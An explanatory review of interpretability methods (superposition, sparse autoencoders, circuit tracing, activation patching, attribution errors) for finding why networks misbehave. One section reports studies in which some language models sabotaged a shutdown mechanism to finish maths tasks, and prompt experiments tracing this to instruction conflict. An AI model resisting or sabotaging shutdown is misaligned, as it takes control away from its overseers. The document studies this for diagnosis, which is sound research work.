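# Using interpretability to find why neural networks misbehave and why some perform better

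## What it means to explain a network from the inside

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows. Interpretability is the study of what such a network computes between input and output, and which of its parts do the computing. Older methods of explanation mostly mark the regions of an input that influenced an output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the aim of newer work as recovering the algorithm itself. People usually turn to interpretability when a network misbehaves, or does better than a similar one, and they can't tell why from its test scores.

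Networks with similar test scores can follow different rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Write $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ for the number of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ characters of a string of length $n$. A network that counts accepts any string with $o(n)=c(n)$. A network that checks nesting also requires $o(j)\ge c(j)$ at every position, so that no parenthesis closes before one has opened to match it. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so the two rules fitted the training data equally well. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested strings like `())(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing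 parentheses but breaks the nesting rule. One group of networks accepted nearly all such strings and another group mostly rejected them. A few networks judged them by the first character alone. They cannot have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it gets half of the bad ones wrong.

The same split occurs with natural text. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". According to *Understanding the Inner Workings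 of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did better on such pairs used syntactic features, while the others used something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order.

A test can reveal these differences without anyone opening the network, but someone must first suspect the shortcut to write the test. McCoy and colleagues found the difference using sentences written to expose a shortcut they already suspected. Li and colleagues instead looked inside networks, using only ordinary strings, on which both rules give the same answer. They searched for internal patterns that singled out the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. Networks with such a pattern usually followed the nesting rule.

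### The parts of a network

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It may have memorised a similar sentence, or it may have first identified the state as Texas.

The model cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). A stack of layers then transforms the vectors step by step, and the numbers at any point in the stack are called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, so only the activations can change from one input to another. If the model does work out Texas, something in its activations has to differ between this prompt and the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

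In a transformer each layer adds its result to a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. For one token, after $L$ layers, it is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}(a_l + m_l)$$

where $x_0$ is the token's original vector and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the contributions of the two halves of layer $l$. Anything an early layer adds about Texas stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. And since the stream is a sum, a researcher can delete one term, or put an average in its place, and see what changes in the output. That operation is ablation.

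The term $a_l$ comes from attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. A head moves information between tokens by assigning a weight to each earlier token, then copying a transformed version of the information there to the current position. The model has to produce "Austin" after "is", and only attention heads can carry information from "Dallas" to that position. The term $m_l$ comes from a block of neurons (an MLP layer) that processes each position separately. Each neuron outputs one number. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, so a neuron usually doesn't stand for a single concept such as Texas or capitals.

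Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or output that the network represents, often as directions in the space of activations. If a Texas feature has direction $W_1$ and strength $x_1$, and a capital-city feature has $W_2$ and $x_2$, the activation contains $x_1W_1+x_2W_2$, and a later layer can pick out either part. The definition of a feature is not settled. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and tentatively uses one in which a feature is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

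The same paper explains why neurons respond to mixtures of features. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because an active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far such toy results carry over to real networks. A more recent review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), focuses on how wide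 a layer must be for the features to be read back despite the overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_i$ from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad \text{minimising } \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The squared term penalizes error, and the other term pushes most of the strengths $f_i$ to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 directions were active on a given token, and their sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the directions were never active over ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues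 call the directions "features", but "latents" is a safer word because a direction may not match a property that the model uses.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. To find the one behind "Austin", Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's neurons with 30 million latents from a relative of the sparse autoencoder and traced which latents drove which. Latents for Dallas drove latents for Texas, which combined with latents for naming a capital to drive "Austin". The model also used a shortcut, a more direct path from Dallas to "Austin". Because they had traced the circuit in a substitute for the model, it was a hypothesis about the original, so they tested it there. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas latents and switched on those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This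 is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step on this prompt. However, they report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their method takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

The California swap is close to steering, in which a researcher adds or subtracts a direction to change a model's behaviour. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (reissued 2026) reports the best-known case. When the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was held at ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When held at three times its maximum, a latent that responds to bugs in code made the model print an error message for a correct program. Pushed strongly negative, the same latent made the model ignore a misspelt variable and predict the result the program would have given without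 the bug. The researchers had named these latents only from the texts that activate them, so the effects support those names. But a latent at ten times its natural maximum is far outside its normal range, so the experiment is better evidence of what the latent can do than of what it ordinarily does.

### Part, data and design

Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally, and later, after another "Aunt", a model writes "Sally". We can explain this in three ways. The first is to identify the part of the network responsible. Transformers contain induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. The second is to identify the training data that made such a head useful. The third is to identify what in the network's design or training objective made the head likely to form. All three explanations can be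 true at once, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Testing a claim about a part of a network requires intervening while the network runs, by ablating the part or copying in its activation from another run, and checking whether the behaviour changes. Finding a part that accompanies the behaviour is not enough, because the part may even hinder it, as happened in some of the parentheses networks. Two kinds of attention head predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule. Some always attended to the offending positions, and when Li and colleagues flattened the attention in networks with such heads, the networks got worse at rejecting badly ordered strings. The more common kind switched its target according to whether the string's last character was itself an offending position. Networks with those heads followed the nesting rule just as often, but flattening their attention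 made them better at it. The choice of inputs also matters. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effect there was a poor guide to its effect on unusual strings (a correlation of 0.24).

To blame the data, one has to change the data and train again. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads. They first scored each training sample $z$ by

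$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta f$$

where $\theta$ stands for the head's own weights, $\mathcal{L}(z)$ for the training loss on the sample, $f$ for a measure of how well the head does its job, and $H$ for the curvature of the loss. The score estimates how $f$ would move if the sample counted for slightly more in training. The top samples were highly repetitive: XML, LaTeX, even meaningless strings of the same few letters. Chen and colleagues then retrained four models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the high-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples brought the heads on sooner. Random samples in the same number made almost no difference. All the models ended with similar heads, however, so the repetitive text governed when the heads formed more than whether they did. For models of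 one and seven billion parameters Chen and colleagues only inspected the top samples, without retraining.

To find out how a design choice affects a network, researchers need to vary that choice across many training runs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found that induction heads developed in their small attention-only models only when there were at least two attention layers, which makes sense because the head depends on information from an earlier layer. In the parentheses experiments, no one-layer network learned nesting, while networks with two or three layers could learn either nesting or counting. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favoured counting in one- and three-layer networks but nesting in two-layer networks, which is hard to explain simply by one rule being easier to learn. Li and colleagues trained 15 networks for every combination of settings, varying the starting weights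 and the order of the data. Comparing two single runs would prove little, because McCoy's 100 copies of BERT generalised differently despite having the same design and training data.

How much of this someone needs depends on their purpose. Someone diagnosing a failure needs to find the faulty part so they can repair it, and then the training data that caused the fault so they don't train it into the next version. Someone who wants to learn how a network solves a task can often stop at the circuit. Explaining why one network outperforms another takes more, because a component found only in the better network may have nothing to do with its advantage. The persuasive experiment is to remove the component and see whether the advantage disappears, or to add it to the weaker network and see whether the gap closes.

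### Explanation as a form of evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiments of its own, goes further and argues that internal explanations should count as evaluations alongside benchmark scores. It starts from a situation like that of the parentheses networks, where two models behave identically but one has a sound mechanism and the other a brittle one. A correct account of the mechanisms can distinguish the two models when a score cannot. It is hard to know whether an account is correct, so Lee and colleagues set three conditions for establishing that.

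Claims about how a network works must be falsifiable: some intervention could prove them wrong. Debugging depends on this, because editing part of a network based on a false claim repairs nothing. Lee and colleagues think many current claims don't meet this standard. Intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. Sometimes several features seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose among them.

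Claims must also be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism should appear in repeated runs and on inputs unlike those where the researcher found it. This matters most when the output looks fine. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor". Spanish requires a choice of gender that the English sentence leaves open. Suppose a neuron causes the model to choose the masculine word, and in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The training data then can't show whether the neuron detects doctors, which would make the model biased, or men, which would mean the neuron is working correctly.

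The third condition, that claims be predictive, decides between the two readings. The readings imply different results for sentences with a female doctor or a man of another profession, and a researcher can write down those results in advance. If this worked reliably, researchers could find a model's weak points before any user did.

Lee and colleagues grade four families of method against the three conditions, and none meets all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, partly because their latents change with the training data, and get a "maybe" on the other two. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, pass on reproducibility and get two maybes. Concept bottleneck models, which route every prediction through concepts that experts have labelled, are falsifiable but not predictive. Attention patterns fail all three. These grades are the judgement of Lee and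 colleagues, not measurements, and the grade for attention patterns is too harsh, since Li and colleagues used them to predict behaviour on unfamiliar strings.

Li and colleagues predicted the rule successfully even though some of the predictive heads were suppressing it, so prediction may not require features that cause the behavior. But *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that, across five tasks, internal features with a causal role in the answer predicted whether a language model would be correct more robustly than features without one, especially when the inputs shifted. The two results concern different problems. Li and colleagues had 270 networks trained on one task and could learn from them which patterns go with which rule. Someone with a single misbehaving model can't do that, so a causal feature seems the safer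 choice.

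## Setting up a comparison and finding the responsible parts

To find the part of a network responsible for a behaviour, a researcher first reproduces the behaviour enough times to know how often it occurs. They then choose a contrast, meaning a closely matched case where the behaviour is absent, and a number that measures the difference between the two cases. After that, they look for components that account for the difference. The search comes last because it will produce a ranking of components for almost any contrast, including a badly chosen one.

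### Cheap checks

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so they could finish a set of maths problems. One possible explanation was a drive to survive. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, investigated the behaviour by changing the prompt. An interpretability researcher might instead have looked for a self-preservation feature.

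In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version of the experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro runs a command to get each maths problem and submits its answers at the end. On the third use of the command, a message warns that the next use will shut down the machine. If the model runs the command again, it can't submit its answers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model did so immediately, so even a quick look around the file system first counted as a failure. Palisade had used a looser standard, counting only successful sabotage as a failure.

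The model complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the opening message included a warning that a shutdown notice might come and that the model must allow it. In the remaining runs, the model wrote in its reasoning about finding a way to finish the task or save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told the model explicitly that the shutdown instruction took precedence over every other instruction and that it should keep calling the command, and compliance reached 100%. They added the second point because the model had sometimes made no call at all, reasoning that this was how to accept a shutdown, so some of the apparent resistance was an attempt to comply.

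Two further changes distinguished a survival drive from conflicting instructions as the cause of the resistance. A survival drive should be strongest when the model faces destruction, but compliance stayed at 100% when the prompt said that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. Resistance caused by conflicting instructions should disappear when the conflict is removed. Rajamanoharan and Nanda restored the original instructions but moved the shutdown request to after the model had submitted its answers, and it again always complied. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in all three of these conditions.

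The two hypotheses predicted different behaviour, so changing the prompt was enough to tell them apart without an internal explanation. An internal search in the original setting would also have been hard to interpret. Runs that resisted and runs that complied probably differed in how the model had read its instructions, so any component that separated them might have had nothing to do with survival. The model's written reasoning helped in forming the hypothesis, which the prompt changes then tested. In 33% of the non-compliant runs under the original prompt, the model wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

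The study does not rule out a weak preference for self-preservation, and its wording may not work in other settings. Palisade's clarified prompts reduced resistance without ending it, and they worked less well when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which behaviour again depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction. Some readers of the Gemini study objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is already the worrying behaviour, since staying on helps with almost any goal. One reply was that a goal taken from a prompt is easier to control than one the model carries between contexts. Both sides attribute the resistance to the unfinished task but disagree about how worrying it is.

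Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since adopted this order as a general rule. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's reasoning, and designing new methods only when those fail.

### Choosing what to compare

If changing the prompt doesn't settle the question, the researcher has to compare activations, and the choice of comparison limits what they can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations on this prompt carry information about the language, the landmark and the kind of fact required. Comparing them with the activations on "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts that handle the landmark, and comparing them with those on an Italian version picks out the parts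 that handle the language. Each comparison misses any component that does the same thing on both prompts, even a necessary one. For example, the Louvre comparison will miss a component that only establishes that the answer should be a place.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows how easily this can mislead. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found three attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" to create the contrast, they detected only one of the three. When they instead replaced the first "John" and the first "Mary" with other names, almost every version of their method detected all three. The second contrast changes the names themselves,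 so it traces where the model handles them.

Both prompts should also be ordinary text. Some researchers create the second input by adding random noise to the first, which can make the network malfunction in ways it never would in normal use. On normal sentences, the name movers' average attention weight on "Mary" was 0.58. With noise, the weights were 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the heads that normally guide the name movers fully recovered the model's preference for "Mary" after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise.

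Many failures can't be studied by comparing a prompt that triggers them with one that doesn't, because the same prompt gets an acceptable answer on one occasion and a harmful one on another. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead compared good and bad answers that the same model gave to the same prompt. They collected 35 pairs from one misbehaving OpenAI model and 148 from another with a different fault. The comparison works only if the model produces both kinds of answer, and a latent that contributes equally to both cancels out. Dupre la Tour and Mossing think the answers should come from the model under study, since the aim is to find what caused them. For reward models, which score answers to train other models, the training data already contains pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the software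 library *reward-lens* (2026) uses those.

If the fault appeared during fine-tuning, the researcher can compare the model with an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved before the fault appeared. They run both on the same text and rank latents by how much their activity has changed. This can reveal unexpected changes, but fine-tuning alters many things at once, and the largest change may have nothing to do with the fault. In earlier work, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used this method but tested only the latents that had changed most, because steering with every latent would have taken too much compute. They could have missed a latent that changed little but mattered a lot. They later found that latents chosen by contrasting answers influenced the behaviour more often than those chosen by comparing models. They expect comparing models to do even worse after broader fine-tuning. The method also requires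 two closely related models, because a direction in one network has no obvious counterpart in another that was trained separately.

### Choosing a number to explain

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. For the sentence about John and Mary, researchers usually try to explain the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change this difference. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, it can change the logit difference by roughly the same amount regardless of what the other components add.

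Probabilities lack this property. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability from 50% to 88%, or from 99% to 99.9%. Using probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads in the name task. Zhang and Nanda's name swap had already lowered the probability of "Mary" to 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that, and their test missed one of the two heads. The test found both when they used logit difference. The choice of measure can even change where a fact appears to be located. In a larger GPT-2 model, the effects Zhang and Nanda measured at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens with probability, but only 1.22 times with logit difference.

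The logit difference also has a weakness. A patch that simply damages the model makes its predictions more uniform, which lowers the logit of a confident wrong answer and so increases the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They also warn against using accuracy in an exploratory search, because it reflects only the component that happens to change the model's answer, even if others contributed as much. Accuracy is better suited to checking a finished circuit.

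Harmful answers are often whole paragraphs, so comparing a single pair of tokens is not enough. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the log-loss of the whole answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely. Researchers who are not interested in a particular answer can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's full set of output probabilities has changed.

### Ablation and patching

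The simplest way to test a component is to ablate it. Zero ablation replaces its activation with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many texts, and resample ablation with its activation on a different input. These methods can give very different results. Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference on an average prompt and 6 on the prompt under study. If later layers respond linearly, zero ablation removes all 6, but mean ablation removes only the extra 1 specific to this prompt. Zero has no particular meaning for most components and may be a value the later layers never receive in normal use. *reward-lens* recommends zero ablation only when no matched pair is available.

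Activation patching usually takes three runs. The model first processes the clean prompt, where it gives the answer of interest, and the researcher saves its activations. It then processes the corrupted prompt, which is the other half of the contrast. In the third run it processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved clean one. If $M$ is the chosen number, the patching score is

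$$\text{score} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run and −1.0 in the corrupted run, and patching one head raises it to 2.2. The score is $(2.2+1.0)/(3.0+1.0)=0.8$, so the head's clean activation restores 80% of the gap. But the head may not compute that 80% itself, because its clean activation includes the results of earlier layers' computation on the clean prompt. A late component can therefore score highly by passing on those results. The scores of different components needn't add up to 1, and a component that reduces the logit difference can score below zero.

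Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. If C requires both, corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so the necessity test finds all three components. The sufficiency test finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other corrupted. If C requires only one of them, restoring either is enough, so the sufficiency test finds all three. The necessity test finds only C, because corrupting A or B alone leaves the other intact.

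Real networks have this kind of redundancy. When a researcher ablates a name mover head in GPT-2 small, a backup head that previously had little effect takes over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this self-repair in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation showed only about 30% of the original component's effect. Someone who hopes to repair a fault by disabling one part needs the necessity test, but a weak result may only mean that a backup exists.

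A search usually begins with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and token, and moves on to single heads, neurons or latents. Patching several neighbouring layers together can give a clearer result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one layer. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of a group was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the effects of its layers patched one at a time. Once the important parts are known, path patching tests how they connect by letting a change in one component reach only one chosen later component. It can show, for example, whether a head affects the answer directly or only through another head.

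### Estimating many effects at once

Each patch needs its own run of the network, which is too slow for every latent in a large dictionary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use a sparse autoencoder with two million latents, so they estimate the effect of mean ablation from a gradient. Let $a$ be the activation at one token and $\bar a$ its average over many texts. Let $d$ be the latent's direction, scaled to length one, and $L$ the loss on the answer the model gave. Mean ablation moves the activation along $d$ until its component in that direction is average:

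$$a' = a - \big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

For a small move, the change in the loss is approximately the gradient $g=\nabla_a L$ multiplied by the move:

$$\Delta L \approx g\cdot(a'-a) = -(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

This estimate is the latent's attribution. If $g\cdot d=-0.4$ and $(a-\bar a)\cdot d=2.5$, the attribution is $-(-0.4)(2.5)=1.0$, so removing the latent should raise the loss by about 1.0. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the answer's probability, this makes the answer about 2.7 times less likely. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every latent, and each estimate takes two more small multiplications. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the attribution over the prompt's tokens and subtract the same quantity for the good answer. They use the whole activation's component along $d$ and ignore the autoencoder's encoder, so other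 latents with overlapping directions can affect the result.

The two factors separate what a latent could do from what it did. The gradient measures how strongly a push along $d$ would change the loss, and the second factor measures how far the latent's activity was from its average. A latent with a gradient of −0.4 but only average activity gets an attribution of zero, because it could have caused the answer but didn't on this occasion. Steering also shows what a latent could do. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge latent made Claude describe itself as the bridge, but that latent can't explain a strange answer to a prompt where it is inactive. Dupre la Tour and Mossing checked their top latents by suppressing them in the misbehaving models and amplifying them in well-behaved ones. Suppression is better evidence of what caused the original fault, because amplification only shows that the latent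 can produce a similar one.

Attribution fails when the gradient at the current activation differs too much from the gradient over the rest of the change. Suppose a latent of strength $s$ lowers the loss by $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. Reducing $s$ from 6 to its average of 0 raises the loss by 0.498. But the curve is nearly flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so attribution estimates a rise of only 0.015. The latent would rank near the bottom despite its large effect. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the average and the actual activation. In this example, ten evenly spaced points recover 0.498.

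In transformers, the problem often arises in attention, where one token can take nearly all the weight, so small changes to the scores have little effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. *AtP* (2024) recalculates the attention weights exactly and approximates only the steps after them, so it misses fewer important components.

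The errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimates with exact patching and found a weak correlation ($R^2=0.27$), with estimated effects about twice the true ones. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the error on the five most important components in fourteen combinations of model and task. The error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of true effects. In GPT-2's name task, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so it dropped out of the top 20.

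Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the way later layers respond and correct it with the second-order term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change that patching makes to the activation and $H$ is the curvature of the output. The correction reduced the error in most of their tests, but for one model of 410 million parameters it raised the error from 22% to 47% until they split the change into smaller steps. On models of eight billion parameters or more, the basic correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours per task, while integrated gradients, calculated separately for each head, would have taken about 25 GPU-days. However, the correction needs at least two backward passes for every head, while patching a head exactly needs one forward pass, so exact patching looks simpler and less compute-intensive for a short list of heads.

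A later method makes more use of exact patches. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors of many components on a single prompt tend to be in the same direction, so a small sample of exact patches can correct the estimates for the rest. On the neurons of a nine-billion-parameter model, this gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same running time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates. Over many prompts of one factual task, a correction learned from earlier prompts cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%. For most debugging, it is sensible to rank components by gradient and then intervene on the top ones, as described in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026).

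### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph extends the calculation to the links between latents, which a ranked list doesn't show. These links run from the input tokens through to the output. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method, which produced the Dallas, Texas and Austin circuit described earlier. The method first replaces the network's MLP layers with transcoders. A transcoder learns to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input, using sparse latents that a person may be able to interpret, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to several later layers.

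The researcher then runs one prompt and records the attention patterns and the transcoders' errors. With both of these fixed, the substitute reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source latent $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

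where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s\to t}$ is the amount by which one more unit of it would directly change the target's input. If the strength is 3 and the direct effect is 0.2 per unit, the edge has a weight of 0.6. Since the attention is fixed, the path between two latents is linear, and these direct effects don't suffer from the flat gradients that spoil ordinary attribution. They are exact only for the substitute, however. A large error node means that an important part of the computation lies outside the latents, and no amount of labelling will explain it.

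The graph also describes a single prompt. Unlike patching, it has no built-in contrast, so it includes latents that would be just as active if the model were behaving well. Comparing the graph with one for a matched prompt is a better way to diagnose a fault. Even then, the graphs won't explain why an attention head attended to the wrong tokens.

People outside the large laboratories can now use the method. Anthropic has released open-source tools for it and applied them to two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The library, *circuit-tracer*, calculates the graph, displays it for annotation and lets the user change a latent to test the result. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts graphs and a joint report by researchers from five organisations who replicated and extended the work. For models without ready-made transcoders, users can train cross-layer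 transcoders with the *CLT-Forge* library (2026).

The graphs still take a lot of memory and human labour. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used *circuit-tracer* to study whether models plan ahead, kept only the 7,500 most influential latents in each graph, partly because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had to train transcoders for a four-billion-parameter model before tracing anything, and human experts then worked out the final circuits from the graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce this labour by grouping related latents automatically. For someone with one misbehaving model and no transcoders, a graph is worth making mainly when patching has found the important parts but not how they work together.

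## Testing whether an explanation is true

Patching, attribution and graphs all produce claims that certain components cause a behaviour. One of the most closely examined comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's completion of the John and Mary sentence to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The circuit is a useful example because it did well on some tests and badly on others.

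If an explanation is right, removing the components it identifies should stop the behaviour. If the behaviour continues, either those components don't matter or other components can compensate for their removal. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, which led them to the backup heads. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. For some sets of heads the results were very different, so the circuit was still incomplete.

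The components should also produce the behaviour on their own. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average, while leaving the MLP layers in place. The logit difference was 3.10, against 3.56 in the intact model, so the circuit kept 87% of it. A low figure would mean that the circuit lacks an important part. Even a high figure should be interpreted with care, because Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that such scores change a lot with small changes in how the researcher ablates the rest of the model.

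Other abilities should survive the removal. Deleting GPT-2's entire first layer would stop it from answering "Mary", but only because the model could then do almost nothing. Researchers who report that an ablation removed a behaviour should also report its effect on the model's loss on ordinary text and its performance on similar tasks.

The explanation should also predict results on inputs that weren't used to find it. The name circuit works by avoiding the repeated name, so the model should make more mistakes if the text repeats the right name as well. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from under 1% to almost a quarter. Lee and colleagues cite an explanation that failed this kind of test. Researchers had identified a "refusal" feature on text formatted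 as chat, but it did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

Finally, an explanation should do better than random components and rival explanations. Without this comparison, a good score may be weak evidence about the network. For example, sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also do well on common summary scores, so these scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has captured anything the network learned. Some heat maps for image classifiers have a similar problem.

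### How a correct measurement can mislead

An explanation can pass several of these tests and still be wrong about how the network normally works. One cause is patching along a single direction. If $h$ is the activation on the current input, $h^*$ the activation on another input and $v$ a direction of length one, the patched activation is

$$h' = h + \big((h^*-h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

This should transfer only the information that $v$ carries. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how it can do something else. In their simplest example, a network with three neurons turns an input $x$ into the activation $h=(x,0,x)$ and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The third neuron does all the work, since nothing reads the first and the second is always zero. Now take $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and patch from an input $x^*$:

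$$h'=\Big(x+\tfrac{x^*-x}{2},\ \tfrac{x^*-x}{2},\ x\Big), \qquad 2h'_2+h'_3 = x^*$$

After the patch, the network gives the output it would give for $x^*$, even though $v$ doesn't involve the third neuron. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the first neuron and uses it to activate the second, which is inactive in normal use. The changed output therefore doesn't show that the patch found where the network stores its input.

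Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small's name task. They optimised a direction in one MLP layer so that patching it would change the answer as much as possible. Patching this direction cut the logit difference by nearly half, but patching the whole layer did not reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, most of the effect disappeared. Both checks take little enough compute to run on any direction found by optimisation.

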